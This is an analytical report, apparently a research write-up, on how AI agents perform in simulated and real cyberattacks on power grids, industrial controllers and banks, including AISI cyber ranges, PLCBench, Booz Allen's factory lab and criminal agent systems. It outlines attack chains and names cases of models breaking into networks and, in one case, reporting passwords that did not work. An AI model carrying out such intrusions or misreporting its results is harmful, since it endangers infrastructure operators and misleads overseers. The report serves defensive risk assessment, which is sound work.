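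The Iberian blackout shows why people should not blame hackers before engineers have finished investigating. It also shows that losing many generators in quick succession can bring down a large grid, although no attacker has ever caused such a sequence.

### An AI-coordinated attack on many small energy sites

Some security researchers worry that an AI system could break into hundreds of wind farms, solar parks and batteries, learn how each one works and shut them down together, so that the grid loses more power than its reserves can replace. Small sites are attractive targets because they often have no security staff, their owners manage them remotely and many use the same products.

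The idea of attacking a grid through many small devices predates the concern about AI. In *BlackIoT* (2018), Soltan, Mittal and Poor simulated an attacker who switches on large numbers of household appliances at once. In their model of the Polish grid, a 1% increase in demand started a series of failures that cut off 86% of the load.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick answered them a year later in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019). They used a more realistic model of a large North American grid, including the protective systems the earlier work had mostly left out. In their simulations, an attack could force the operator to disconnect some customers or split the grid into parts, but a complete blackout was unlikely. Their result is the better guide because real grids have these protections, and the British blackout of 2019 was broadly consistent with their model.

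Forescout comes closest to putting forward the whole scenario of an AI-coordinated attack on the grid, though it has done so in separate parts. *SUN:DOWN* (2025) disclosed 46 flaws in the products of three solar manufacturers and described how an attacker might disturb the grid by controlling enough inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to it. In September 2026, Forescout warned that copies of a capable model could attack many controllers at once.

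Others support parts of the argument. Lee told ProcessOnline that the growth of batteries and distributed energy will leave owners with much greater blind spots if they don't monitor their systems. Ginter and colleagues expect consequential attacks to increase again in 2026 and 2027, but mainly because they think the recent fall in ransomware was temporary.

Some of the steps have already happened in real attacks, but mostly without AI:

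| Step | In real attacks | With a documented AI role |
|---|---|---|
| Find many exposed sites with similar equipment | Yes, in France and Poland | Partly: the attackers in the Siemens advisory used AI-generated scripts against exposed controllers |
| Disrupt controllers at many sites within a day | Yes, at about 700 French sites and more than 30 Polish ones | No |
| Stop the generators at many sites together | No, the Polish farms kept producing | No |
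| Remove more power than a grid's reserves can replace | No | No |
| Run the whole attack without human steps | No | Only in simulation, as in the Cooling Tower test of a single industrial network |

AI would help least with coordinating such an attack. Making many machines act at the same time takes little more than a clock, and the attackers in France and Poland easily hit their targets within hours. Most of the effort goes into preparing for sites that differ, since each may have its own remote-access system, controllers and settings. If models can handle those differences reliably, a small group could prepare an attack that would now take a government agency months.

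The attack depends on surprise, so the difficulty is making the agent reliable. In Forescout's laboratory, Claude accidentally disabled a controller. The same mistake at one wind farm a week before the planned attack could alert the owner, the manufacturer and every other customer with the same equipment. The risk of such a mistake grows with the number of sites the attacker needs.

The attacker would also have to guess the state of the grid at the time of the attack. Solar parks produce nothing at night and wind farms produce little on a calm day, so an attacker with access to a gigawatt of capacity may be able to cut only a small fraction of that in power. Operators also adjust their reserves to the weather forecast.

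Repairs might be the bigger problem. After a blackout like Britain's in 2019, the operator can reconnect customers in under an hour because the equipment still works. At some of the Polish sites, the equipment no longer worked and technicians had to replace it. An attack that ruined controllers at several hundred sites might not cause a blackout, but it could prevent operators from controlling those sites remotely for weeks, depending on how many spare devices the manufacturers had in stock.

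## Tests of AI agents on simulated industrial networks

No public report describes an AI agent taking a real attack from an office network to industrial machinery without human help. Testers have given agents this task in laboratories, and in May 2026 the UK government reported that a model had completed a simulated version. Such tests show what a model can do without human direction, which investigators of real intrusions rarely see.

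### How a cyber range test works

Many of the best-known results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Experts build its cyber ranges with a chain of weaknesses, so that each step of an attack leads to the next.

The agent starts with access to the network, as if it had already broken in, and gets an objective, such as taking over every machine. It works alone until it finishes or runs out of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Each token is about three-quarters of an English word. An agent with a budget of 100 million tokens uses a lot of them rereading its own notes and the output of its tools.

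Testers count the steps an agent completes and usually report the average, along with the number of runs that reached the end. The average is more informative for models that never finish. In AISI's corporate range, the steps fall under nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

Earlier tests mostly used "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model breaks into one system to find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles are too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represent defenders' monitoring. A model might solve every kind of puzzle separately and still fail to use a password it found 20 steps earlier.

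### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two ranges are "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In Cooling Tower, an agent has to get through some ordinary IT systems before reaching the industrial part. Cooling Tower proved harder despite having fewer steps.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the oldest, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps, more than two-thirds of the total, but those steps account for only about six of the estimated 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole attack. On Cooling Tower, the most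 recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI had by then raised its estimate of how long the attack would take a person from 14 hours to 20, so its estimates of human time are evidently rough.

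Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT sections of Cooling Tower and did not finish it. AISI pointed out that the failure therefore didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, though it wasn't evidence of skill either. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed at the same stage a few weeks later, The Decoder reported. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), though AISI later gave the figure as three.

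AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

AISI's post does not explain how the agent got from the IT systems to the industrial part in the three successful runs, or what it did there. The agent may have followed the route the designers intended or found a shortcut they had overlooked. It is also unclear whether the last steps required any understanding of the machinery, or only a few commands that the controllers would accept from anyone. The result shows that a model can complete an attack chain that ends in a control system, at least in simulation, but it is weak evidence that the model understands the physical process being controlled.

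### A harder network for newer models

AISI does not appear to have published Cooling Tower scores for any newer model. It has since built harder corporate networks, which test the kind of work that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 got stuck on in their first attempts at Cooling Tower.

The hardest test so far is Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The designers separated the corporate, management and research systems and protected the machines with automated security software. The agents started with a network connection but no account, and had to gain control of the research systems.

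The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs. The five hours in the headline were evidently not typical, since *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

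The agents had some advantages they would not have against a real company. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, one of the main protections in Windows. A misconfigured router also let the model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network, so it could skip machines it was supposed to break into first. Zorz also notes that the network was small and had no real users or old systems. Industrial sites have many old systems, which could confuse an agent but also give it more ways in.

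Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on its first two ranges, has tested GPT-6 Astra on current commercial software and hardware, again with no planted weakness. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So models no longer need testers to plant weaknesses, though they still fail at most of the harder targets.

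Given these results, a current model would probably get through the IT part of Cooling Tower more often than Mythos Preview did in May, but we can't tell from them what it would do with the controllers afterwards.

### How little ten attempts settle

Three successes in ten attempts could come from a model that normally succeeds half the time and had bad luck, or from one that normally succeeds one time in six and had good luck. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. The Wilson interval suits small samples and has these limits:

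(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of successful runs, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the limits are about 11% and 60%.

| Test | Successful runs | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, first Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
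| The Last Ones, later Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Cooling Tower, later Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as the first, but the two intervals overlap heavily. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small sets of results, gives a p-value of about 0.37, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The later version may well be better, since it also finished a range that the first could not, but the number of completed runs alone is not enough to show that.

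The intervals also account only for random variation between runs. Every run took place on the same simulated network, so a thousand runs would give a precise success rate for Cooling Tower but would not show how the model would do at another plant.

A low success rate might still be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts works is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If each has an 11% chance, it is 44%. But testers can reset a simulated network after each failure, while a failed attempt on a real utility has lasting effects and might break a server and alert staff to the intrusion. Repetition would therefore work better against many weak targets than against one particular plant.

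### Larger budgets and longer tasks

Folkerts and colleagues found that performance rises with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same number of steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and they saw no sign of the gains levelling off. An operator can get this improvement by spending more money, without any extra skill.

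At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, a run of 100 million tokens would come to about $230. A government or a successful ransomware gang could afford hundreds of such runs, so a score at a fixed budget probably understates what a determined attacker could get from the same model.

AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving by measuring their "time horizon". It gives each model many small hacking tasks and compares the model's success with the time an expert would need for each task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability, meaning it should succeed four times out of five at tasks that take an expert that long. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, partly because the best models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

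In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow almost threefold at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell by how much, because both models solved nearly all of its longest tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours.

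The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI removes any single model from the data. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's tests of general software work (METR is a research non-profit). The human times are a weaker part of the method, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more.

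The doubling time is at best an indirect guide to progress in industrial attacks. The tasks test skills such as exploiting websites and working out how a program functions, and AISI leaves its ranges out of the calculation because it had only two. The progress on Cooling Tower is more relevant. Within a few months, agents went from a best run of three steps to complete attacks, but two data points are too few to establish a trend.

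### From controller access to a harmful state

In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a network connection to a real programmable logic controller and asked them to push the process it controlled into a harmful state. The controllers came from Siemens, Schneider Electric, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. The processes, which included tanks and heating systems, were simulations that responded to the controllers' commands in real time.

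The agent started with the controller's address, the type of process it ran and the goal of the attack. It had to find out by trial and error which protocol the controller used and which of its stored values affected the process. Each attempt was limited to an hour and 100 actions. To succeed, the agent had to keep the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds, for instance by holding a tank above 85% full while the control program counteracted the attack.

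Zhou and colleagues judged success from the network traffic and the state of the simulated process, and ignored the agent's own reports. This was sensible, because during the 2025 espionage campaign Claude reported passwords that didn't work.

Five models made 240 attempts between them and succeeded in 75. The attempts failed mainly at two points:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it, of 240 |
|---|---|
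| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 |
| Caused a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

The first big obstacle for agents was learning to communicate with the controller. They read valid data in 118 of 120 attempts on two of the four controllers, but in only 24 of 120 on the other two. Once an agent could read a controller's data, it nearly always managed to change a relevant value, but it often failed to keep the process in the target state. In the hardest process, which had four connected tanks, the agent had to overfill one tank while holding another between two levels. Agents succeeded in only 11 of the 33 attempts in which they had changed a relevant value in that process.

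GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 attempts (79%, with a 95% interval of 67% to 92%), while the other four models each succeeded in between five and 15. GPT-5.5 changed a relevant value in 40 attempts and reached the goal in 38 of those, so the physics rarely stopped it once it had changed such a value.

GPT-5.5 started without the site-specific details that real attackers spend months collecting, and it found enough of them by experiment in under an hour. This complicates the idea that the need for process knowledge will keep attackers from doing harm. The agent had the advantage that the processes were small and it could watch the effects of its changes. In a separate comparison, the share of attempts that reached the goal after a relevant change was 64% when agents had more information about the process and 44% when they had less. An intruder who can read the operators' screens would have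 a similar advantage.

Still, keeping a tank too full for half a minute is not the same as damaging equipment. The simulated processes had some automatic protections, but no operators who might notice an agent changing one value after another. The experiment also did not allow some things a real attacker could do, such as replacing the controller's program.

### Booz Allen's model factory

Tests by the US contractor Booz Allen covered more of the attack chain, from the edge of the network to control of a physical machine. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a laboratory built to resemble a factory, with hundreds of IT and OT devices, real controllers, a SCADA system and a robotic arm. The AI models received only the boundaries of the networks they could attack. They met all eight objectives, and in the last test one model found the arm, took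 control of it and moved it.

In one run, a model got from the outer boundary to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Human defenders would have had little time to react, though that depends on how quickly the attack set off an alarm.

The models also recovered from mistakes. One tried to alter the operators' screens but edited the wrong copy of the display. When it saw that nothing had changed, it found the copy in use and edited that instead. It also found a gateway with open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. In Monterrey, Claude had singled out a gateway as valuable, but nobody got past the login page. Booz Allen's test shows how much an attacker could gain from such a gateway if it served many controllers.

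The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as human attackers do. Firewalls and other defences slowed them, and one controller at first rejected a stop command, but the models often found a way around these obstacles.

In the test, a model needed a person's approval before causing any physical effect, so a person supervised the most important step. An attacker could approve every request or remove the rule, though. The score of eight out of eight counts objectives rather than attempts, so it is not a success rate comparable to AISI's. Booz Allen also sells a product for disrupting AI-run attacks, which gives it a reason to present them as fast and hard to stop.

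### Frenos's test of attack plans

In the study with by far the most attempts, models planned attacks but did not carry them out. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach particular objectives. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the study included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts to build a complete attack plan.

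Three of the ten models produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts. With so many attempts, luck matters much less than in AISI's tests. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made 252, and the Wilson interval around 90% runs from about 86% to 93%.

But this is a precise measurement of planning, which is much easier than carrying out an attack because the steps in a written plan don't have to work. Reading the controller's data takes one short line in a plan, yet 98 of the 240 attempts in *PLCBench* failed before the agent had done it. The model that edited the wrong display in Booz Allen's laboratory also had a reasonable plan, and its mistake became clear only on the live system.

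Good plans would still be useful to attackers, especially to a team that can carry them out but has little experience of industrial sites.

Other features of the study make its results hard to use. Frenos, which sells security products, did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the tests or tell whether the three best models are on public sale. Oddly, three models that Frenos classed as frontier succeeded in only 18% to 32% of attempts, while the best foreign open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, succeeded in 36%. This may be because some of the frontier models refused to help, in which case their scores partly measure safeguards instead of ability.

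Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that better tools could have improved the scores. He is probably right, because feedback also helped the agents in *PLCBench*.

### Defenders, alarms and real equipment

AISI's first two ranges had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so an agent could try hundreds of passwords or probe every machine on the network with no consequence beyond the tokens it used. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Zero Energy added automated protection but still had no human or AI to respond to an intrusion. GPT-6.2 Astra spent a median of 15 hours in that network, which would have given a competent security team many chances to remove it.

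It therefore matters how noisy the agents are, but the published results include little information about this. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that agents can already explore systems without necessarily setting off alerts. That may be true of a careful agent, but the ranges could not have shown it because they did not penalize noise.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues reported running an attacking AI agent on several corporate and military-style cyber ranges, first alone and then against AI agents that tightened security, watched for intruders and responded to them. The defenders worked in one of three arrangements: a single agent guarding a machine on an important route through the network, a separate agent on every machine, or one agent with full control of all the machines.

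Without defenders, the attacker's success rate was between 41% and 100%, depending on the network. With defenders, it fell to between 0% and 55%. On two networks, one with six machines and one with 30, the best defence cut the success rate from 100% to 0%. On a military intelligence network, the attacker took all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. The defender was less effective on a simulated company's network, where it slowed the attacker to about a third of its former speed and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%.

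The fall is large enough to suggest that scores from undefended ranges greatly overstate what an agent could do to an alert organisation. Some of the tests lasted only an hour, and a real intruder can come back the following week, so the results do not show that AI defenders can hold out for long. The defenders could also start securing the network while the attacker was still exploring it, whereas many real intruders have been inside for months before anyone looks. Alias Robotics, where several of the researchers work, develops one of the defending models, and their partner CYBER RANGES sells ranges. Both companies therefore benefit from the conclusion that tests need defenders.

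These networks were simulated, and an AI defender would face an extra difficulty in a working plant. The defenders protected machines partly by changing the machines' settings, which plant owners avoid because such changes can stop equipment. The smaller of the two defending models showed the danger of such changes even on the simulated corporate network. It detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model, but failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

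Tests on simulated equipment also understate the consequences of an attacker's mistakes. When Claude permanently disabled Forescout's controller, the attack was over, but in a fully simulated range the researchers could have restored the controller and tried again. *PLCBench* and Booz Allen's laboratory used real controllers, which makes them better evidence on this point. But Zhou and colleagues restored the controllers and the simulated process to a known state after each attempt, while an attacker at a real plant would have to deal with whatever the previous attempt had broken.

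## Theft through banks and payment systems

Large payment thefts usually work like the frauds that SWIFT warned about in 2016, in which thieves got a member of the network to send an instruction that looked valid, without attacking the network itself.

Thieves can create a false payment instruction by logging in as a bank employee, taking over a company that relays instructions for many banks, or changing the account number in a supplier's record and waiting for the next payment run. Without hacking anything, they can also convince the person who approves payments that the boss wants the money sent. An AI model could help with any of these methods, but thieves have already used most of them without one.

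### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, kept part of its reserves in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Thieves spent months inside Bangladesh Bank's network, and accomplices opened accounts under false names at a Manila branch of RCBC, a Philippine bank. On Thursday 4 February 2016, after staff in Dhaka had left for the weekend, the thieves used Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT connection to send the New York Fed 35 payment orders worth $951 million.

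The New York Fed at first rejected all 35 orders because they lacked the names of intermediary banks, as Das and Spicer of Reuters found in *How the New York Fed fumbled over the Bangladesh Bank cyber-heist* (2016). The thieves added the names and sent the orders again.

| Orders | Value | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About $850 million | The New York Fed held them back |
| 1 | $20 million | Deutsche Bank queried it, and the money came back from Sri Lanka |
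| 4 | $81 million | The money reached Manila, and about $15 million came back |

Luck saved most of the money. The RCBC branch was on Jupiter Street, and Jupiter was also the name of a tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran, so staff in New York looked more closely at the orders. The Sri Lankan payment failed because the thieves had misspelled "foundation" in the payee's name and Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, queried it.

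A language model would almost certainly have corrected the spelling and might have supplied the missing bank names, but it probably would not have flagged the street name as a problem. AI could therefore have made the theft $20 million larger and saved the thieves an hour or two, though this is a guess about an attack that happened years before such models existed.

Bangladesh Bank's own record of the messages it had sent should have exposed the theft, but the thieves' malware stopped the printer that produced paper copies, and staff took this for an ordinary fault. By the time they understood, the New York Fed had closed for the weekend. Their request to freeze the money reached Manila on a public holiday, and by the time RCBC dealt with it, the branch had processed withdrawals of about $58 million. Much of the money went through casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not then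 cover. Bangladesh has pursued the missing $66 million through the courts for years.

### The theft through C&M Software

Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, settles transfers within seconds at any hour. Large banks connect to it directly, but many smaller institutions go through a technology company such as C&M Software. In the early hours of 30 June 2025, thieves used C&M's systems to send payment orders in the names of several of its customers. The money came from those institutions' reserve accounts at the central bank.

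According to the São Paulo police, a C&M employee had sold the thieves his login and run commands for them, for a total of about R$15,000 (roughly $2,750). Nobody has published the full amount the thieves tried to send. Brazil's Federal Police say they took more than R$813 million, or about $150 million. The largest known victim, BMP, which provides banking services to other firms, lost R$541 million. It recovered about R$160 million within days, and police froze R$270 million in an account that had received stolen money. Those sums may overlap.

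The payment system's checks missed the theft because the orders arrived over an approved connection with valid credentials. People outside the system noticed it first. BMP found out when another institution called before dawn about an unexpected transfer of R$18 million, and a cryptocurrency company held back some of the money after seeing unusually large purchases overnight.

In September 2025 Brazil's central bank set a limit of R$15,000 on each transfer from institutions that connect through companies like C&M. Under that limit, thieves would need more than 54,000 transfers to move R$813 million. A simple program can send that many, so the limit mainly gives people more time to notice the theft.

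### The Indian lenders and the first warnings

Thieves took about $2 million from two Mumbai lenders on 8 and 9 October 2026, according to a police complaint cited in Business Standard's *China-linked tools used in AI-driven cyberattacks on Indian financial firms* (2026). The money left the lenders' ICICI Bank accounts in more than 700 instant transfers, averaging under $3,000 each.

Non-bank lenders like these keep money at a bank and use software to instruct the bank whom to pay when they approve a loan. The instructions travel through an application programming interface (API), a link that lets one company's software send commands to another's. According to the complaint, the hackers had compromised the APIs that ICICI Bank uses to connect with such lenders.

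This kind of link is a good target because theft through it looks much like a lender's normal business. A bank can often catch fraud by stopping payments to unfamiliar people, but a lender pays new borrowers every day. The sums were also about the size of a small loan.

It is unclear whether AI played any part in the Mumbai theft. On 9 October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned about attacks on financial firms, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026). On 4 November the agency updated the warning and blamed a group it calls Crafty Falcon for AI-driven break-ins at lenders, financial technology firms and cryptocurrency exchanges. It didn't name the victims or say whether the Mumbai lenders were among them. The loss is field evidence, though it rests on the complaint. The only link to AI is that the theft happened at about the same time as the attacks CERT-In described,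 and in a similar way.

CERT-In named four tools that the group used, all of which had been freely available online: ARTEX, PentAGI, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports that tools of this kind can write attack scripts for a particular target, adapt malware when a system responds and carry out much of an attack with little human help. The group returned to some firms that had only partly fixed their weaknesses after earlier alerts. It also favoured weekends and holidays, as the Bangladesh Bank thieves had.

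If CERT-In is right about how the group used these tools, people probably supervised the attacks. Somebody still had to choose the firms and arrange a destination for the money. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* (2026) reports that the money went to mule accounts at various banks, and that the criminals quickly moved it on or withdrew it. Nothing in the Indian warnings suggests that a model recruited the mules.

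CERT-In also said that AI agents had cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours. That would leave defenders far less time than they had against the thieves SWIFT described in 2017, who watched a bank's staff for months before sending anything. But a lender's payment link is simpler than a central bank's payment desk and already runs without staff, so an intruder has less to learn there, with or without AI. Without timings for individual break-ins, outsiders can't tell how much of the time saved was due to the agents.

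### CERT-In's second November warning

In mid-November CERT-In described another set of unauthorised payments. The victims included banks and other financial firms, companies that support government-linked payments, and platforms that pay suppliers or business partners. The agency's text, quoted at some length in The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), describes a different method from the one in the Mumbai complaint.

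The attackers in these cases got into ordinary business software rather than attacking the payment links directly. They changed records or approval permissions, then let the legitimate payment process run. For example, an intruder could replace a supplier's account number with his own. When the accounts department approved the supplier's usual monthly invoice, the bank would receive a genuine order to pay the intruder.

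Checking the sender's identity does not stop this attack because the sender is genuine. CERT-In said the attackers exploited gaps in independent verification, reconciliation (comparing payments with what the company owed) and in the review of changes to records. Calling the supplier before accepting a new account number would stop the simplest version of it.

CERT-In did not say how much money the victims had lost or who had taken it. The Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, part of the home ministry, has described losses from the wider attacks only as "multi-crore". A crore is 10 million rupees, a little over $100,000, so the losses could be a few hundred thousand dollars or many millions.

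The evidence that AI was used in the payment cases is weaker than the label "AI-assisted" suggests. Nothing on CERT-In's list of what went wrong in those cases requires an AI model. Its details about AI agents come from a separate search for intruders across businesses, government bodies, universities and research organisations. In that search, CERT-In found agents exploring networks, rewriting attack code after errors and dividing the work among themselves.

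In the passages that The Hacker News quotes, CERT-In does not explain how it knew that agents had taken part in the thefts. In an earlier advisory, the agency called the activity consistent with the "documented multi-agent capability of these tools", which suggests it relied at least partly on what the tools can do. Investigators may well have found the tools on victims' machines or on servers the attackers used, but nobody else can judge unless CERT-In publishes more.

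The false payments are therefore field evidence, reported by an official agency that did not name the victims. The claim that they involved AI is the agency's assessment. If it is right, the attacks were at least assisted, but there is too little information to say whether any were supervised.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

The evidence that attackers used AI is stronger in South Korea, but there they took data. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) gives the financial regulator's mid-October count of 16 firms affected since the start of the month and about 100,000 personal records exposed. Shinhan Bank accounted for about 25,000 of the records and KB Kookmin Bank reported 119. The published accounts don't mention any false payments.

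CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traced the campaign to servers and coding sessions the attacker had used. ARTEX is an agent for testing networks that a Chinese security engineer published this year. It has no model of its own and must connect to one from another company. The engineer made it private in October, after the Korean attacks.

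Reports differ on which models the attacker used. According to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), the attacker used ARTEX with Claude Code and models such as Claude. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker ran DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in separate Claude Code sessions. Both accounts may be right, since users can connect Claude Code to other companies' models. For the same reason, the use of Claude Code doesn't prove that the attacker used a Claude model to break into a bank.

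The sessions also contain clues about the attacker. In one, the user asked where hackers usually sell Korean data and how to find Telegram groups that trade in it, which suggests the attacker meant to sell the records. In another, the user asked for a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in Maoming, in southern China. CrowdStrike thought these details were probably the attacker's own, but they might belong to a false identity. A man who answered the phone number that CrowdStrike published said he knew nothing about the matter. The company had only "moderate confidence" that the attacker was a financially motivated Chinese speaker.

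This is good field evidence of an AI-enabled attack on banks. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike described it as a person using agents to attack many organisations in a short time, so the attack appears to have been supervised. The public accounts do not show how often the person stepped in.

Pape (2026), in *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites*, found that the attackers had reached the banks indirectly and that the apparent failures were basic lapses in security. Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, reports a similar view from CrowdStrike. By 8 October the regulator had found deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms it had reviewed, nearly a quarter. An AI agent that can try many firms quickly is most useful when many of them have weak security.

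Customers may have reacted more strongly than the data loss alone justified. Park (2026), in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*, reports that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by about 20 trillion won, or 3%, in 11 days. Deposits move for many reasons, so the breaches may explain only part of the fall.

South Korea requires financial firms to keep their internal networks separate from the internet. Officials are considering relaxing the rule so that banks can use AI defences. This would give banks better tools but remove some of the separation that makes an intruder's work harder.

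Besides the attacks in South Korea and India, CrowdStrike found a China-linked group using ARTEX to spy on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to Business Standard. Treating these cases as one campaign would be a mistake, because anyone could download ARTEX before October, and its use in two attacks is weak evidence that the same people carried out both. Spying is also a different activity from stealing money, even if some of the software is the same.

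### CyberCartel

CyberCartel is a criminal group whose members have attacked Latin American financial institutions for more than a decade. On 21 October 2026, the security company Straiker reported that the group had built a system of AI agents called CARLIY0S. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* reported more than 400 targets.

According to Straiker's *CARLIY0S*, the system runs on PentAGI, one of the four tools that CERT-In named, and uses Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus, and xAI's Grok. The operators gave Claude four roles in which it assessed possible attacks, debated targets and sent a final decision through an arbiter agent. Five "Grok miners" collected stolen information.

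Straiker got its evidence from the group's own systems. On 24 September it obtained a copy of a database with 4,493 records, including passwords, account information and API keys, which let software identify itself to another company's system. Much of the database was email addresses (2,911) and account numbers (903). Straiker also found 43 credentials for payment infrastructure and more than 270 reports on weaknesses at victims, which could be worth far more to a thief than the email addresses.

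The phrase "fully automate" claims more than this evidence supports. The settings show what the group wanted its agents to do, and the database shows that the group had collected valuable material. To show that agents ran whole attacks, Straiker would need records of particular break-ins that list each decision and identify the person or agent who made it. The system would be autonomous if the arbiter picked a target and started the attack without asking anyone, but supervised if the arbiter only sent a recommendation to an operator.

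The figure of 400 counts targets, which were not necessarily victims. Straiker describes stolen credentials and weaknesses, but its evidence does not establish that the group sent a false payment through any of those institutions.

Straiker sells protection against AI-run attacks and coined the label "AI-powered Persistent Threat" for the group. Its commercial interest is no reason to dismiss a database taken from the criminals' own system, but nobody has published an independent examination of that database. The case is field evidence that a criminal group used several commercial models together against banks. The claim that the models worked autonomously gets a lower grade because Straiker inferred it from the system's design.

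### Cloned voices and faces

Some thieves deceive a person who has the authority to send money, and that person then makes the payment with valid credentials. These thieves never enter the victim's network.

The best-documented case is the theft from Arup, a British engineering company, in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message, apparently from the company's finance chief in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, but was reassured by a video call in which the finance chief and several colleagues seemed to take part. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million), and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

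Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had made the fake participants from existing video and audio of the real people. Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim and said nobody had compromised its internal systems. The banks in this case only carried out Arup's orders, although Marcus has described the victim as a Hong Kong bank.

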